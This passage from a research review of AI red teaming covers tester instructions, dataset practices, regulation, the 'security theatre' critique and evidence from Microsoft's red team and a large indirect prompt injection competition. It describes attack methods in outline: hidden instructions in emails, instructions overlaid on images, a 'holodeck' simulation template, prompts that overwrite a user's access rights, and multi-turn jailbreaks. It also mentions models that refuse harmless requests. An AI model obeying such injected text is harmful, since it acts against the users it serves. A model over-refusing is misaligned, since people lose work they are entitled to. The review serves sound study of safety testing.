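The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than one might expect from 20,812 results. The researchers noted which of the five original templates had each feature, rather than adding or removing it themselves, and each feature appeared in only two. Anthropic's and the AI Security Institute's templates included examples, while Meta's and the Institute's defined harm. Other differences between the templates, such as tone or subject, could have produced part of the difference in results. Whichever feature was responsible, the gap between two templates that real organisations used was large. The averages imply that attacks from Anthropic's template succeeded roughly 13 percentage points more often than those from Meta's.

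Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the instructions and the target model influence success. In their statistical model, a typical shift from one target to another changed the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by a factor of about 1.31, and a typical shift in the area of harm changed them by a factor of about 1.24. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test.

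This conclusion depends on which models are compared. When the researchers added an as-yet unnamed proprietary frontier model as a sixth target, its defences were so much better that the variation between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035 on the scale they used. This is equivalent to a factor of about 5.7 instead of 1.31. The choice of instructions still affected the results, but no longer nearly as much as the choice of model. Even among the original five, the four properties in the table accounted for only about 6% of the variation in outcomes.

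Most of the findings held for the frontier model. As a target, it resisted attacks more often than the open models, and the length of the instructions made no detectable difference when the researchers analysed it alone. As the attacker, it succeeded more often than GLM-4.7-Flash, and length and detail again made a difference. However, the main statistical tests for examples and definitions showed no clear effect until the researchers removed the term that accounted for differences between the five templates. They removed it because the template largely determines both features, but without that term, the analysis treats thousands of attacks as separate evidence about a contrast that rests on five documents.

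All of the testers were also simulated by a language model. The researchers gave it instructions written for people because those are easier to rewrite one feature at a time. A person might skim a long brief, ignore a bad example or try something odd out of boredom, and an experienced tester might ask the organiser what the brief means. Feffer and colleagues hope their results will prompt studies with people, and do not present the simulations as a substitute. Every success rate also depends on a single judge's verdicts, a problem that affects most red-team figures.

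Despite these doubts, the advice to publish the instructions along with the success rate still holds. Success rates can't be compared without them, and a low rate for some harm may reflect the instructions as well as the model. Where the exact wording could help an attacker, the researchers propose describing the instructions along the thirteen dimensions instead.

### Who builds the tests

Programmes also differ because the people who write the briefs and choose the prompts have different habits. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. All had backgrounds in computer science, fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how a bank or a laboratory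 organises its testing, but they do show how people make the public datasets that others reuse.

Twenty of the 22 practitioners thought of red teaming as a search through endless possible prompts for the ones that work, so they cared about success rates and about covering as many of the possibilities as they could. The other two treated it as recognising bad content, such as hate speech or a chatbot contradicting itself. They started with answers labelled as harmful or not, and measured how accurately a system matched those labels. Because the two groups measured different things, they could test the same chatbot and get results that can't be directly compared.

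Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the split to training. They trace the search view to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and the other view to language processing. Their figures fit this only loosely, since at least 12 of the 14 participants who described themselves as specialists in language models or language processing must have taken the search view. Training may still influence how people see the task without determining it.

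The influence of available data is easier to see. Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets, sometimes because little else was available when they started. One chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison with their results. This is a good reason and limits arbitrary variation, but it also means the new study uses the same idea of harm as the old ones. A participant who worked with BeaverTails, a widely used set of harmful questions, found that most of its entries were rewordings of the same few actions, so a model could pass hundreds of them and have been tested on only a handful of different problems.

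Reusing a dataset doesn't guarantee the same test either. One researcher removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, another standard set, because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Another took most of his prompts from requests for illegal advice and few from fake news about celebrities, which he considered less serious. Both decisions are defensible, but anyone who saw only the dataset's name in a report would assume the researchers had run the tests its creators intended.

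People who built datasets from scratch also had to choose what to include. One team collected social stigmas from people and from research papers, then kept the ones that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. That scope could be justified for a product sold only in the United States, but it would leave out stigmas that matter to customers in Seoul. A researcher working abroad could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

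The language used for testing can matter as much as the law. One participant asked a model, in English and in Chinese, whether using a phone for a long time would harm his eyesight. In English, it replied sarcastically that he would ruin his vision, but in Chinese it told him to stop worrying and carry on. Testers using only one of the languages would have recorded one bad answer and missed the contradiction.

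Nineteen of the 22 tested single questions and answers. Only three studied longer conversations, although one of them described how a model that refuses a direct question about building a bomb may give the details after several innocent-looking turns. For the shop, single-question tests would cover a customer who demands a refund outright, but not one who spends ten messages establishing that her parcel never arrived.

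None of the participants had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, though several thought it would help. One said it takes a professional to judge instructions for making poison gas. Few designed tests with a particular group of users in mind, such as children or older people, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that the question "risk for whom" often went unanswered.

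### Security exercise or social inquiry

Researchers disagree about what AI red teaming should cover. Sinha and colleagues argue that it is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and should borrow its methods. They point out that real attackers take the easiest way in, so a team that attacks only the model isn't imitating a realistic adversary.

A comparison of 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming found that none of the AI papers reported a planning stage with the client, a scan of the system or an attack on its conventional software. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. The two communities apparently have opposite gaps, although papers are an imperfect guide to practice. An academic who tests a public chatbot has no client to plan with, and a company that plans carefully may never publish anything.

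If Sinha and colleagues are right, the shop should hire a security team and add people who understand language models. Before the test, the team and the shop would agree on written *rules of engagement*, setting out what the testers may attack, which adversary they are imitating, what they must not damage and who hears about the flaws. They would profile likely attackers from records of real fraud. They would also rank attacks by how much each adds to what a criminal can already do, so getting the assistant to give a recipe that anyone can find with a web search would rank low, and a hidden instruction that moves money would rank high.

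Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that some people reject the comparison between AI red teaming and cyber red teaming. These critics argue that AI systems differ in kind from ordinary software, so they need their own centres for reporting flaws and their own reward schemes for finding them. They also argue that adopting cybersecurity's habits would lock in the wrong structure while the field is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices. That is a fair answer to the worry about rapid change, but it is less convincing for harms that involve no intruder.

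Gillespie and colleagues focus mainly on those harms and treat red teaming as a social practice as well as a technical one. They ask who decides what counts as harm and who does the work. They compare AI companies with early social media platforms, which relied on their own engineers to judge content and often underestimated the harm to women and to racial and sexual minorities. OpenAI did bring in more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its 2023 release, but they came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that polices abuse on online services.

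Gillespie and colleagues, who are researchers at Microsoft, say their essay isn't based on any particular empirical study. Its parallel with social media is suggestive, but it doesn't establish which harms today's red teams overlook. The researchers say commercial teams disclose too little for anyone to know.

One example is work by Hofmann and others, cited by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, which found that language models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard American English. The speakers got worse treatment while using the system normally, so a threat model that starts with an adversary's goals would miss this harm.

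If the shop took this view of red teaming, it would recruit different testers. It might ask customers with limited English, or older customers who write long, muddled complaints, to request refunds they were owed. It would count a wrongful refusal as a failure, even though it saved the shop money. A sociologist or consumer advocate might help decide what fair treatment means, and management would no longer be the only judge of what belongs in the report.

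| | Security exercise | Social inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Starting question | How would an adversary get in? | Who could this system harm, including in normal use? |
| Typical team | Security engineers with AI specialists | Affected users and subject experts with AI specialists |
| Scope for the shop | Mailbox, database, refund tool, fraud | Wrongful refusals, unequal treatment, misleading answers |
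| Who defines harm | The client, with the red team | Ideally, the people at risk as well |
| Likely blind spot | Harm without an intruder | A technical route around the model |

Each answer makes sense for some harms and fails for others, so much of the difference between programmes may be justified even here. Sinha and colleagues leave some room for social harms, since they recommend bringing in psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists when an engagement covers their subjects, but the client decides what it covers. The two views differ most over this control, because a company that sets the scope can exclude harms that don't affect it.

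One clear advantage of the security tradition is that teams have to write down their scope before they begin. If a shop's rules of engagement cover only fraud, an outsider can see that nobody tested for wrongful refusals and can object. The same omission is much harder to spot when testers are told to look for "any harmful behaviour".

### Rules that require testing without fixing a method

Governments could reduce the arbitrary variation by prescribing how to test, but so far they have mostly asked companies to test or submit to checks without specifying the method.

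Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, sets the clearest legal duty to red-team. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which the Act defines narrowly, must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. But the article does not specify a protocol, a minimum number of attacks, the expertise required or the attack success rate at which a model fails.

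The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security is far more detailed than the article, but it lists red teaming as one of several example evaluation methods, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps a person with a dangerous task. Two providers could therefore follow the Code in good faith and produce results that can't be compared.

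Several practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues judged harmfulness by criteria they drew from the AI Act or from the published guidelines of Anthropic and OpenAI. One of them, whose research assessed models against the Act's requirements, settled on 22 categories of risk before testing began. Another practitioner grouped what he found in real conversations with a chatbot into six categories, and the Act would have allowed either number.

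American rules leave at least as much open. The 2024 generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary. It describes red teaming by the public, experts, both together, or people working with AI, and organisations choose what suits them.

Illinois SB 315 instead requires annual independent audits from 2028. If auditors check only whether a company carried out the testing it promised, a one-hour exercise and a three-month exercise could both pass. Readers would learn much more if the audit criteria covered the testers' instructions, time and access.

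President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so for now the companies that sign it still largely decide how hard anyone tests their models.

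There are good reasons to let companies choose their own red-teaming methods. Models change quickly, so a fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models to pass it. A rule that suited a chatbot in 2024 might be useless for an agent that can spend money. These are reasons not to prescribe the attacks, but they don't justify withholding the brief, the time allowed or the testers' level of access. A rule could require companies to disclose all three while leaving them free to choose how they test.

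## The case that red teaming has become security theatre

A company that chooses its own testing method can choose a test it expects to pass, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. This concern recurs in the best-known critique of AI red teaming, which Feffer and colleagues published in October 2024 after reviewing six exercises and 104 research papers. They concluded that red teaming may be a valuable umbrella term for many ways of reducing harm, but that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater".

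Their argument makes five claims:

- Red-team exercises usually have vague goals.
- Testers with a vague goal and little time drift towards harms that are easy to produce.
- Companies disclose little of what the testers find.
- Outsiders therefore can't check whether anyone fixed it.
- Companies and governments still point to red teaming as an answer to almost any concern about AI.

### Vague goals and easy harms

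The six exercises were Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, Anthropic's of Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the public event at DEF CON. Some organisations ran a single round of testing, while others used the first round to decide what to examine next. A few goals were specific, such as looking for risks to national security, but organisations more often asked testers to look for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some early work that testers called red teaming was open-ended experimenting to learn what a model could do.

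Developers keep the goal broad because nobody can list every way a language model might fail, and they hope that a varied group of people, left to themselves, will explore in many directions. Short sessions work against this. Crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and volunteers at live events could complete only one task. A person with half an hour to make a chatbot misbehave will probably try to get it to produce an insult before testing whether it can help someone grow a pathogen. This fits the drift towards easy targets that Feffer and colleagues saw among crowdsourced testers.

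The evidence for this drift comes from crowdsourced exercises. Experts had more time, in two cases six or seven months before release, and explored their chosen risks in more detail. The claim is therefore much stronger for a weekend event than for a laboratory's long-running programme.

Researchers also disagree about what to look for. Feffer and colleagues sorted the 104 papers by type of risk. People disagree about what counts as harm, or how serious it is, for *dissentive* risks such as hate speech. They agree on *consentive* risks, such as leaking private information. Of the papers, 69 studied only dissentive risks, 19 only consentive ones and 14 both, while two left harm to be defined during the test. Some papers assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, and others assumed one who could tamper with the training data.

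Feffer and colleagues think red teaming focuses too much on dissentive risks, where people disagree about whether an output is acceptable. This focus takes attention from harms that nobody would accept, and efforts to suppress contested answers have produced models that refuse harmless requests, such as one about buying a can of Coke. But their count depends on how they sorted the papers. They treat "how to build a bomb?" as a dissentive risk because some people may find an answer acceptable in some contexts. A reader who disagrees would move some papers into the other group.

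Some practitioners share the complaint about vagueness. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) drew on 26 interviews and on observation at three public red-teaming events. One interviewee said that much of what people call red teaming for generative AI is "just scanning for normal things" that developers should have checked anyway. He thought a red team should look for what the organisation hasn't considered.

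### Findings that stay inside the company

Organisations published specific examples of the harmful behaviour their testers had found in only three of the six cases. One released its full set of attacks, and the other two released a selection. Companies held back details of national-security work and of flaws in models that were already public, because publishing an attack can help attackers.

Feffer and colleagues accept that reason, but it doesn't justify everything the companies left out. A developer could name the risk areas it chose not to test without showing anyone how to cause harm. It could also publish what the exercise cost, which none of the six did in full. In their 2026 study of testers' instructions, Feffer and colleagues said developers should report the instructions too, and called results reported without them "uninterpretable".

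Every exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. This is probably the most quoted part of the critique, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that finds a flaw, fixes it and then launches is using red teaming as intended. The researchers also found their cases by searching public reports and news stories, where a model that a company quietly dropped would be unlikely to appear. The cases all date from 2023 or earlier, so they can't show how companies have acted on red-team results since then.

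The difficulty of checking repairs is more serious. Proposed fixes ranged from worked-out training methods to purely conceptual ideas. When a model was already public, its developer often gave no specifics, and no standard existed for reporting how much a fix had helped. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company says it tested its model but gives no details about what it found or fixed. If the shop with the refund assistant announced that its testers had found 40 problems and that it had "addressed" them, readers would not know whether it had lowered the refund limit or only added a line to the assistant's instructions asking it to be careful.

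Outside researchers who reported flaws to developers had mixed results. The vulnerabilities described in published papers have mostly persisted, according to Feffer and colleagues. One exception was an attack that made ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. The researchers told OpenAI about the attack and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work and banned it in its terms of use only after the paper was published.

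Feffer and colleagues also question whether anyone in the process can stop a release. An internal team may never recommend stopping one, because its members work for the company that wants to launch. An external team may be more willing to recommend it, but often has no power to enforce the recommendation. This argument about incentives is reasonable, but the paper cites no case in which a red team asked for a delay and was overruled.

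### An answer to every concern

The 2023 executive order mentions red teaming eight times. To see how others understood the term, Feffer and colleagues read the public comments NIST received when it began writing guidance under the order.

Many companies and civil society groups said the order's definition was vague. Google wrote that people often used "red-teaming" as a "catch-all" for safety testing, which was confusing and could be counterproductive. Even firms with experience of red teaming AI asked NIST for concrete guidance. These comments support the claim that the term implied a more settled practice than existed. They don't suggest that companies were trying to keep the definition vague, though they only show what companies told the government.

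Companies were less willing to give up control. Google wanted rules to require or recommend outside testers only "where necessary and technologically feasible", without explaining who would judge feasibility. It also argued that developers need not publish many of the flaws red teams find, unless users had to take action or had been affected by someone maliciously exploiting a flaw. Civil society groups, including Mozilla, wanted independent teams. If Google's view prevailed, the public would better understand what red teaming meant but would learn little more about what it had found.

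Feffer and colleagues qualify their conclusion. They saw only public material, and they say that industry may use red teaming effectively "behind closed doors". They describe existing tests as necessary but perhaps insufficient. In all six cases, red teaming also revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want organisations to keep using red teaming alongside other kinds of evaluation, and they offer a list of questions to help organisers plan and report it. They therefore criticise the public claims made for red teaming more than the testing itself.

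### How testing becomes a formality

Testers can describe how managers react to unwelcome results, which public reports can't show. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects. It identifies three patterns that weaken the work, which it calls organisational resistance, inertia and mediocracy.

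*Organisational resistance* means that people in the organisation oppose or delay the changes a finding calls for. Much of it arises because red teaming happens late. Eleven participants said it began after the software had been built, and four said it happened just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw may require an expensive redesign and delay the launch. A tester at an outsourcing firm said that on the fifth day of one exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

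Another outsourced tester worked on weather-forecasting software. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors connected to the AI system and generated false reports of disasters. The leadership at first thought the invented disasters might make good social media promotion. Later they were furious and responded to the results by ordering the team to stop the attacks. In his words, they wanted "the blue team to win". By his account, the weakness lay in the system's architecture and the defenders could not repair it.

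*Organisational inertia* means that a red team finds little because its organisation discourages it from looking hard. Internal testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to search for bugs in the training process, where those colleagues have already prepared defences. An outside expert on one team recalled a manager telling them to use their imaginations, since the engineers would already have fixed any successful attack documented online. This steered the team away from regression testing, the easiest way to check whether those fixes worked.

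The researchers use the term *organisational mediocracy* for a company removing the worst problems and stopping there. A red teamer in e-commerce said that her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety. She explained that violations were common in the industry and that regulators were unlikely to single the company out.

Fixed keyword lists have a similar effect. When the same outside expert tested a chatbot developed by the government, he received a list of about 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. His job was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot would produce any of the terms. At a social media platform, a team of four tested a program that writes comments under users' posts. Each member watched for a different set of words, and one said the team's discussions never went beyond those words.

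A list of prohibited terms can catch real violations, and a company with a legal duty to keep certain words out of its product has good reason to use one. But a chatbot could encourage a teenager to stop eating without using any listed term. Testers who work from the list look only for failures that somebody has already thought of, and one of the main reasons to have a red team is to find the others.

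Red teamers often lacked the standing to object. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns, who were poorly placed to tell a product director to delay the launch.

Some accounts are more encouraging. Testers of a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up found that early results fell short of Apple's standards for release on the App Store, which put the company under a lot of pressure. Without those outside standards, the red team's findings might have had less influence. A company building a therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress.

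### Policies without practice, and practice without results

The researchers connect these patterns with *decoupling*, a term from organisational theory for a gap between what an organisation says it does, what it does, and what it achieves. In *policy-practice decoupling*, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In *means-ends decoupling*, it carries out the policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose.

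Suppose a shop requires testers to attack its AI refund assistant before every update. If busy staff skip the test for six updates in a row, an auditor could catch this by asking for dates and logs. Staff could also run every test but check only for rude language, and so learn nothing about refund fraud. An auditor would find this harder to catch, because the logs would be complete and the staff would have followed the rule.

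Means-ends decoupling is most likely when nobody can easily measure whether the work succeeds. Organisations then tend to add procedures, reform them repeatedly and divert resources from the original goal. Red teaming is vulnerable to this because no one knows how many flaws remain after a test, so a manager can count completed tests much more easily than she can judge whether the product became safer.

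Decoupling doesn't require bad faith. The boss who hinted that the defenders should win presumably knew he was spoiling the exercise, but the team working through a keyword list may have believed it was protecting users. Whether keyword testing counts as decoupled also depends on its purpose. It works quite well for obeying a content rule, but becomes a problem when the company presents it as evidence that its product is safe.

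### How much 17 interviews can support

The sample in *Organization Matters* is small and unusual. The researchers recruited people through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest others. Participants were 26 years old on average, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Five were university researchers, who may know little about how a company handles findings before a launch. The keyword lists draw heavily on Chinese content rules, so they are weak evidence about companies in California or Paris.

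The accounts of managers wanting the blue team to win came from the two participants who worked at outsourcing firms. These firms depend on clients for their next contract, so this pressure may be worse there than in a laboratory's own team. The accounts also give only the testers' side. A manager who stopped an attack on weather sensors might say he was worried about false alarms reaching the public.

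Seventeen interviews can establish that these things happen and how, but not what share of red-team programmes are formalities, in China or anywhere else. The accounts still suggest what to look for elsewhere, since only the keyword lists seem peculiar to China, and companies everywhere have launch dates and junior testers.

The interviews by Singh and colleagues are a partial check on this case, and they weaken one part of it. Most of the practitioners interviewed thought red teaming worked best shortly before release, once other assessments were complete. One said that by then the team knows how people will use the product and in what context. Another's team red-teamed only major releases, because testing every small change would cost too much and slow down experiments. A third pointed out that a developer who publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour,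 cannot withdraw a dangerous capability afterwards.

Late testing is a sign of theatre only when the schedule leaves no time to act on the results. A company that finishes testing two days before a fixed launch date has almost no time to fix what it finds, yet it can say it red-teamed the product before release just as truthfully as a company that finishes six weeks before a launch it can delay.

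Singh and colleagues also found that practitioners valued red teaming. One industry specialist considered it among the most faithful evaluations her team had, partly because other ways of evaluating generative models were poor. But a red team has to balance what the report calls "institutional capture and institutional irrelevance". Testers who know the organisation well know where to look but can absorb its habits and blind spots, while those who stay outside keep their independence but may not understand the organisation well enough to be useful.

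### Red teaming as a public signal

A company may benefit from announcing a red-teaming exercise even if the exercise does little to make its product safer. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that red teaming has helped to change the public image of AI safety without providing the safety guarantees that policymakers want. They treat it as one half of a cycle in which developers train a model to follow human preferences (*alignment*), use red teaming to look for gaps in that training, and then train the model again on whatever the testers find.

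Spelda and Stritecky argue that no amount of repeated testing can produce a guarantee. They borrow an argument about ordinary software, where each choice point multiplies the number of routes through a program. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no choices has 2^30 routes, or more than a billion, so testers can try only a sample. They can conclude that the whole program is reliable only by assuming something about how errors are distributed among the untested routes. A language model that accepts almost any text presents the same problem on a larger scale. Attackers can also undo the alignment of some models by training them further, and in one experiment this took fewer than 100 examples.

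This leaves a gap between what the tools can do and what the public wants from them. According to Spelda and Stritecky, companies respond with routines and announcements. They acknowledge that current methods have limits, describe the red teaming they already do, and promise research to deal with the rest. Together, these suggest that someone has the risk under control. Spelda and Stritecky draw on Didier Bigo's work on how organisations that manage threats such as terrorism gain the standing to declare what is safe. They argue that red teaming helped AI companies gain similar standing, and made it easier for the 2023 executive order to accept alignment and red teaming as sufficient for AI safety.

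The technical half of this argument is sound but proves less than it might seem to, because almost no safety test provides a guarantee. A driver can still die in a car that passed a crash test, but the test is worth running if it leads to safer cars. Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite evidence that filters on a model's inputs and outputs can make it harder to abuse, which is an improvement, though not a guarantee. They also suggest using small models built for one purpose, because developers could align and test them more thoroughly. The shop, for example, might do better with a model that can discuss only orders and refunds. Recommending models because they can be tested more thoroughly would make little sense if red teaming were merely for show.

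The political half of the argument has less support. Spelda and Stritecky cite company announcements and the text of the order, but they don't trace how officials came to write it. Officials may have believed the announcements, or may have chosen red teaming because they knew it from the military and computer security. The order also calls for new guidelines, which would be odd if the government already considered existing practice sufficient.

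Spelda and Stritecky rely heavily on the 2024 critique by Feffer and colleagues for their account of how red teams work, including the problems with vague scope, easy targets and poor reporting, so citing both papers for those problems is largely citing the same evidence twice. Spelda and Stritecky add an explanation of why a company would keep paying for weak tests. If the public and regulators respond to the announcement of a test, the company gets much of the benefit whether or not the testers find anything.

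### Theatre, or testing that outsiders can't see

Suppose two companies publish the same statement: "We red-teamed this model for six months and mitigated the issues we found." At the first, the testers found that the model would help a user break into a hospital network, and the company delayed the launch by a month to fix it. At the second, the testers found the same thing, and their manager asked them to leave it out of the final report. Only the second exercise is theatre, but a customer or regulator who has only the statement can't tell the two apart.

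Most of the evidence that Feffer and colleagues collected is about statements of this kind. It shows that companies published too little for outsiders to judge what their red teaming achieved. The testing probably achieved something, since testers found harmful behaviour in all six cases. The Chinese interviews include direct accounts of theatre, in which managers had settled on the answer they wanted before the testers finished, but these accounts come from too few people to show whether the problem is common or rare.

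The charge of theatre is therefore proven for some exercises but not for the practice as a whole. The narrower charge, that outsiders usually can't tell whether an exercise is theatre, has much better support, and it matters even if most red teams are honest. Companies and governments use red teaming to reassure outsiders, who have no good reason to feel safer because of a test they can't assess. The careful company in the example also paid for a month's delay and received no more public credit than its rival. If that continues, its managers may begin to question the expense.

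## The case that red teaming finds dangers other tests miss

A serious red-teaming exercise may still be worth running even if outsiders often can't tell it from an empty one. Defenders of red teaming argue that it finds dangerous flaws other tests miss, because an attacker who fails can try something else. The best evidence comes from a public competition first held in late 2025. Microsoft and firms that test clients' AI systems have also published accounts of what their testers found.

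### Why a fixed test goes stale

A benchmark contains only the attacks its makers knew about. Suppose the shop tests its refund assistant with 500 emails containing hidden instructions, all copied from published research. If the people who built the shop's filter read the same research, the filter may block all 500. A fraudster whose first email fails will write a different one, perhaps disguising the instruction as a note from the payment system, and keep trying until he gets the money or gives up.

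*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks easily got past published defences that had reported an attack success rate of 0%. Automated methods such as PAIR adapt their attacks as human attackers do.

Benchmarks are also limited to harms that somebody has already defined. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team explored whether a language model could run a telephone scam. The testers assured the model that nobody would be hurt, gave it advice on persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The resulting scammer could hold a spoken conversation. The paper doesn't report a trial on real victims, so it shows that someone could build such a system but not how many people it would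 fool. A benchmark that checks whether a model will write a fraudulent e-mail would not have tested for a spoken scam.

Bullwinkel and colleagues see benchmarks and red teaming as complementary, because a new harm that a red team discovers can become part of the next benchmark.

### What Microsoft found in 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024, the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products. Several of the cases the team has described involve flaws that a list of typed questions would probably have missed.

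One image-reading model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when testers placed the same kind of instructions on top of a picture. In another operation, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a system's internal functions, then planted an instruction that made the system write a script using those functions. Running the script gave them users' private data. A benchmark that scored each reply separately could easily have missed how these weaknesses combined to expose that data.

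A third case had little to do with AI. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, and an attacker could reach the company's internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The service's developers updated the program and isolated it from the network. Red teaming clearly led to a repair here, but a routine check for outdated software should have found the same flaw.

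The team also looked for harm that can occur without an attacker. It asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender, and generated 50 images per prompt. The testers then labelled each person's gender by hand to see whether the images followed stereotypes.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. This supports testing whole products, since a real attacker will usually choose the easiest method. But they present only five full case studies from more than 80 operations. They don't report what share of operations found a serious flaw or what share of flaws product teams fixed, and they didn't run benchmarks on the same products. Their account shows that red teaming can find unusual and serious problems, but not how often it does.

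### The competition with 271,588 attacks

The security firm Gray Swan ran a red-teaming competition that provides some of the missing numbers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such competitions are particularly useful for testing models that already resist well-known attacks.

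The contest covered indirect prompt injection, the same kind of attack as the e-mail with hidden instructions sent to the shop's assistant. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing e-mail in the inbox, and must make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

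An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the concealment. This is much better evidence than a verdict from a judge that reads only the conversation.

Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the attack before submitting it for judging. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 464 participants and 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Participants successfully attacked each of the 13 models at least once.

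Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A buyer could not have predicted these differences from a test of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a benchmark of difficult science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

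The most direct support for defenders of red teaming came after the contest, when the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, had a 0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed benchmark built from those attacks would have given Claude Opus 4.5 a perfect score, even though people who wrote new attacks had broken it in 13 scenarios. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models, which suggests that building a hard benchmark requires someone to break the strongest model first.

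A single inventive tester can also make a large difference. One participant told agents that they were in a simulation, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, and gave them a fake control panel. With small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The researchers grouped 63 successful attacks under the template, and this participant wrote all of them.

The contest was easier for attackers than real life in several ways. They could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked some companies to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. That claim seems too strong, because the rates include failed attempts by beginners, and a few skilled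 participants disproportionately influenced the results. An expert might beat the average success rate even under harder conditions.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the competition and commented on its design, and the company's models did best. Its involvement is unlikely to explain a seventeenfold difference between the best and worst models. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't go easy on one company, and OpenAI, Amazon and Meta also helped design the scenarios.

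Developers have since released newer models, so these rates are out of date as a guide to what to buy. Gray Swan has kept the contest running, with rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). This was followed by a three-week public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The bounty covers agents in the software customers use, and should give a more realistic picture than attacks on models with their filters removed.

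### CyberCX's tests of working systems

Security firms test systems that companies have built for their own use. CyberCX (2026), an Australian firm owned by Accenture, reported that half of its penetration tests of AI applications found at least one severe flaw, meaning one that could have let an attacker hack the organisation. This was almost double the rate for web applications, which was 26% according to Shadow AI Watch's summary of the full report.

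A penetration test is narrower than a full red-team exercise, but CyberCX's testers found problems that a benchmark of the underlying model could not have caught. Some applications put the user's identity and access rights in the text given to the model, where a tester could overwrite them with the right prompt. At the shop, a customer might use such a prompt to make the refund assistant treat her as the store manager. This could happen even if the language model had an excellent safety record, because the mistake is using the model to determine who has permission.

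Clients choose which systems to have tested, so the 50% figure does not mean that half of all AI applications have a severe flaw. Suppose a company has ten AI applications. Eight answer simple questions, and each has a 20% chance of containing a severe flaw. The other two can move money, and each has an 80% chance. The expected rate across all ten is 32%. If the company pays to test only the two that can move money, the expected rate in the tester's records is 80%.

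Selection can also make the figure too low. As Shadow AI Watch points out, companies that never pay for security testing probably have more flaws than CyberCX's clients. Nobody can tell from the published rate which effect is larger.

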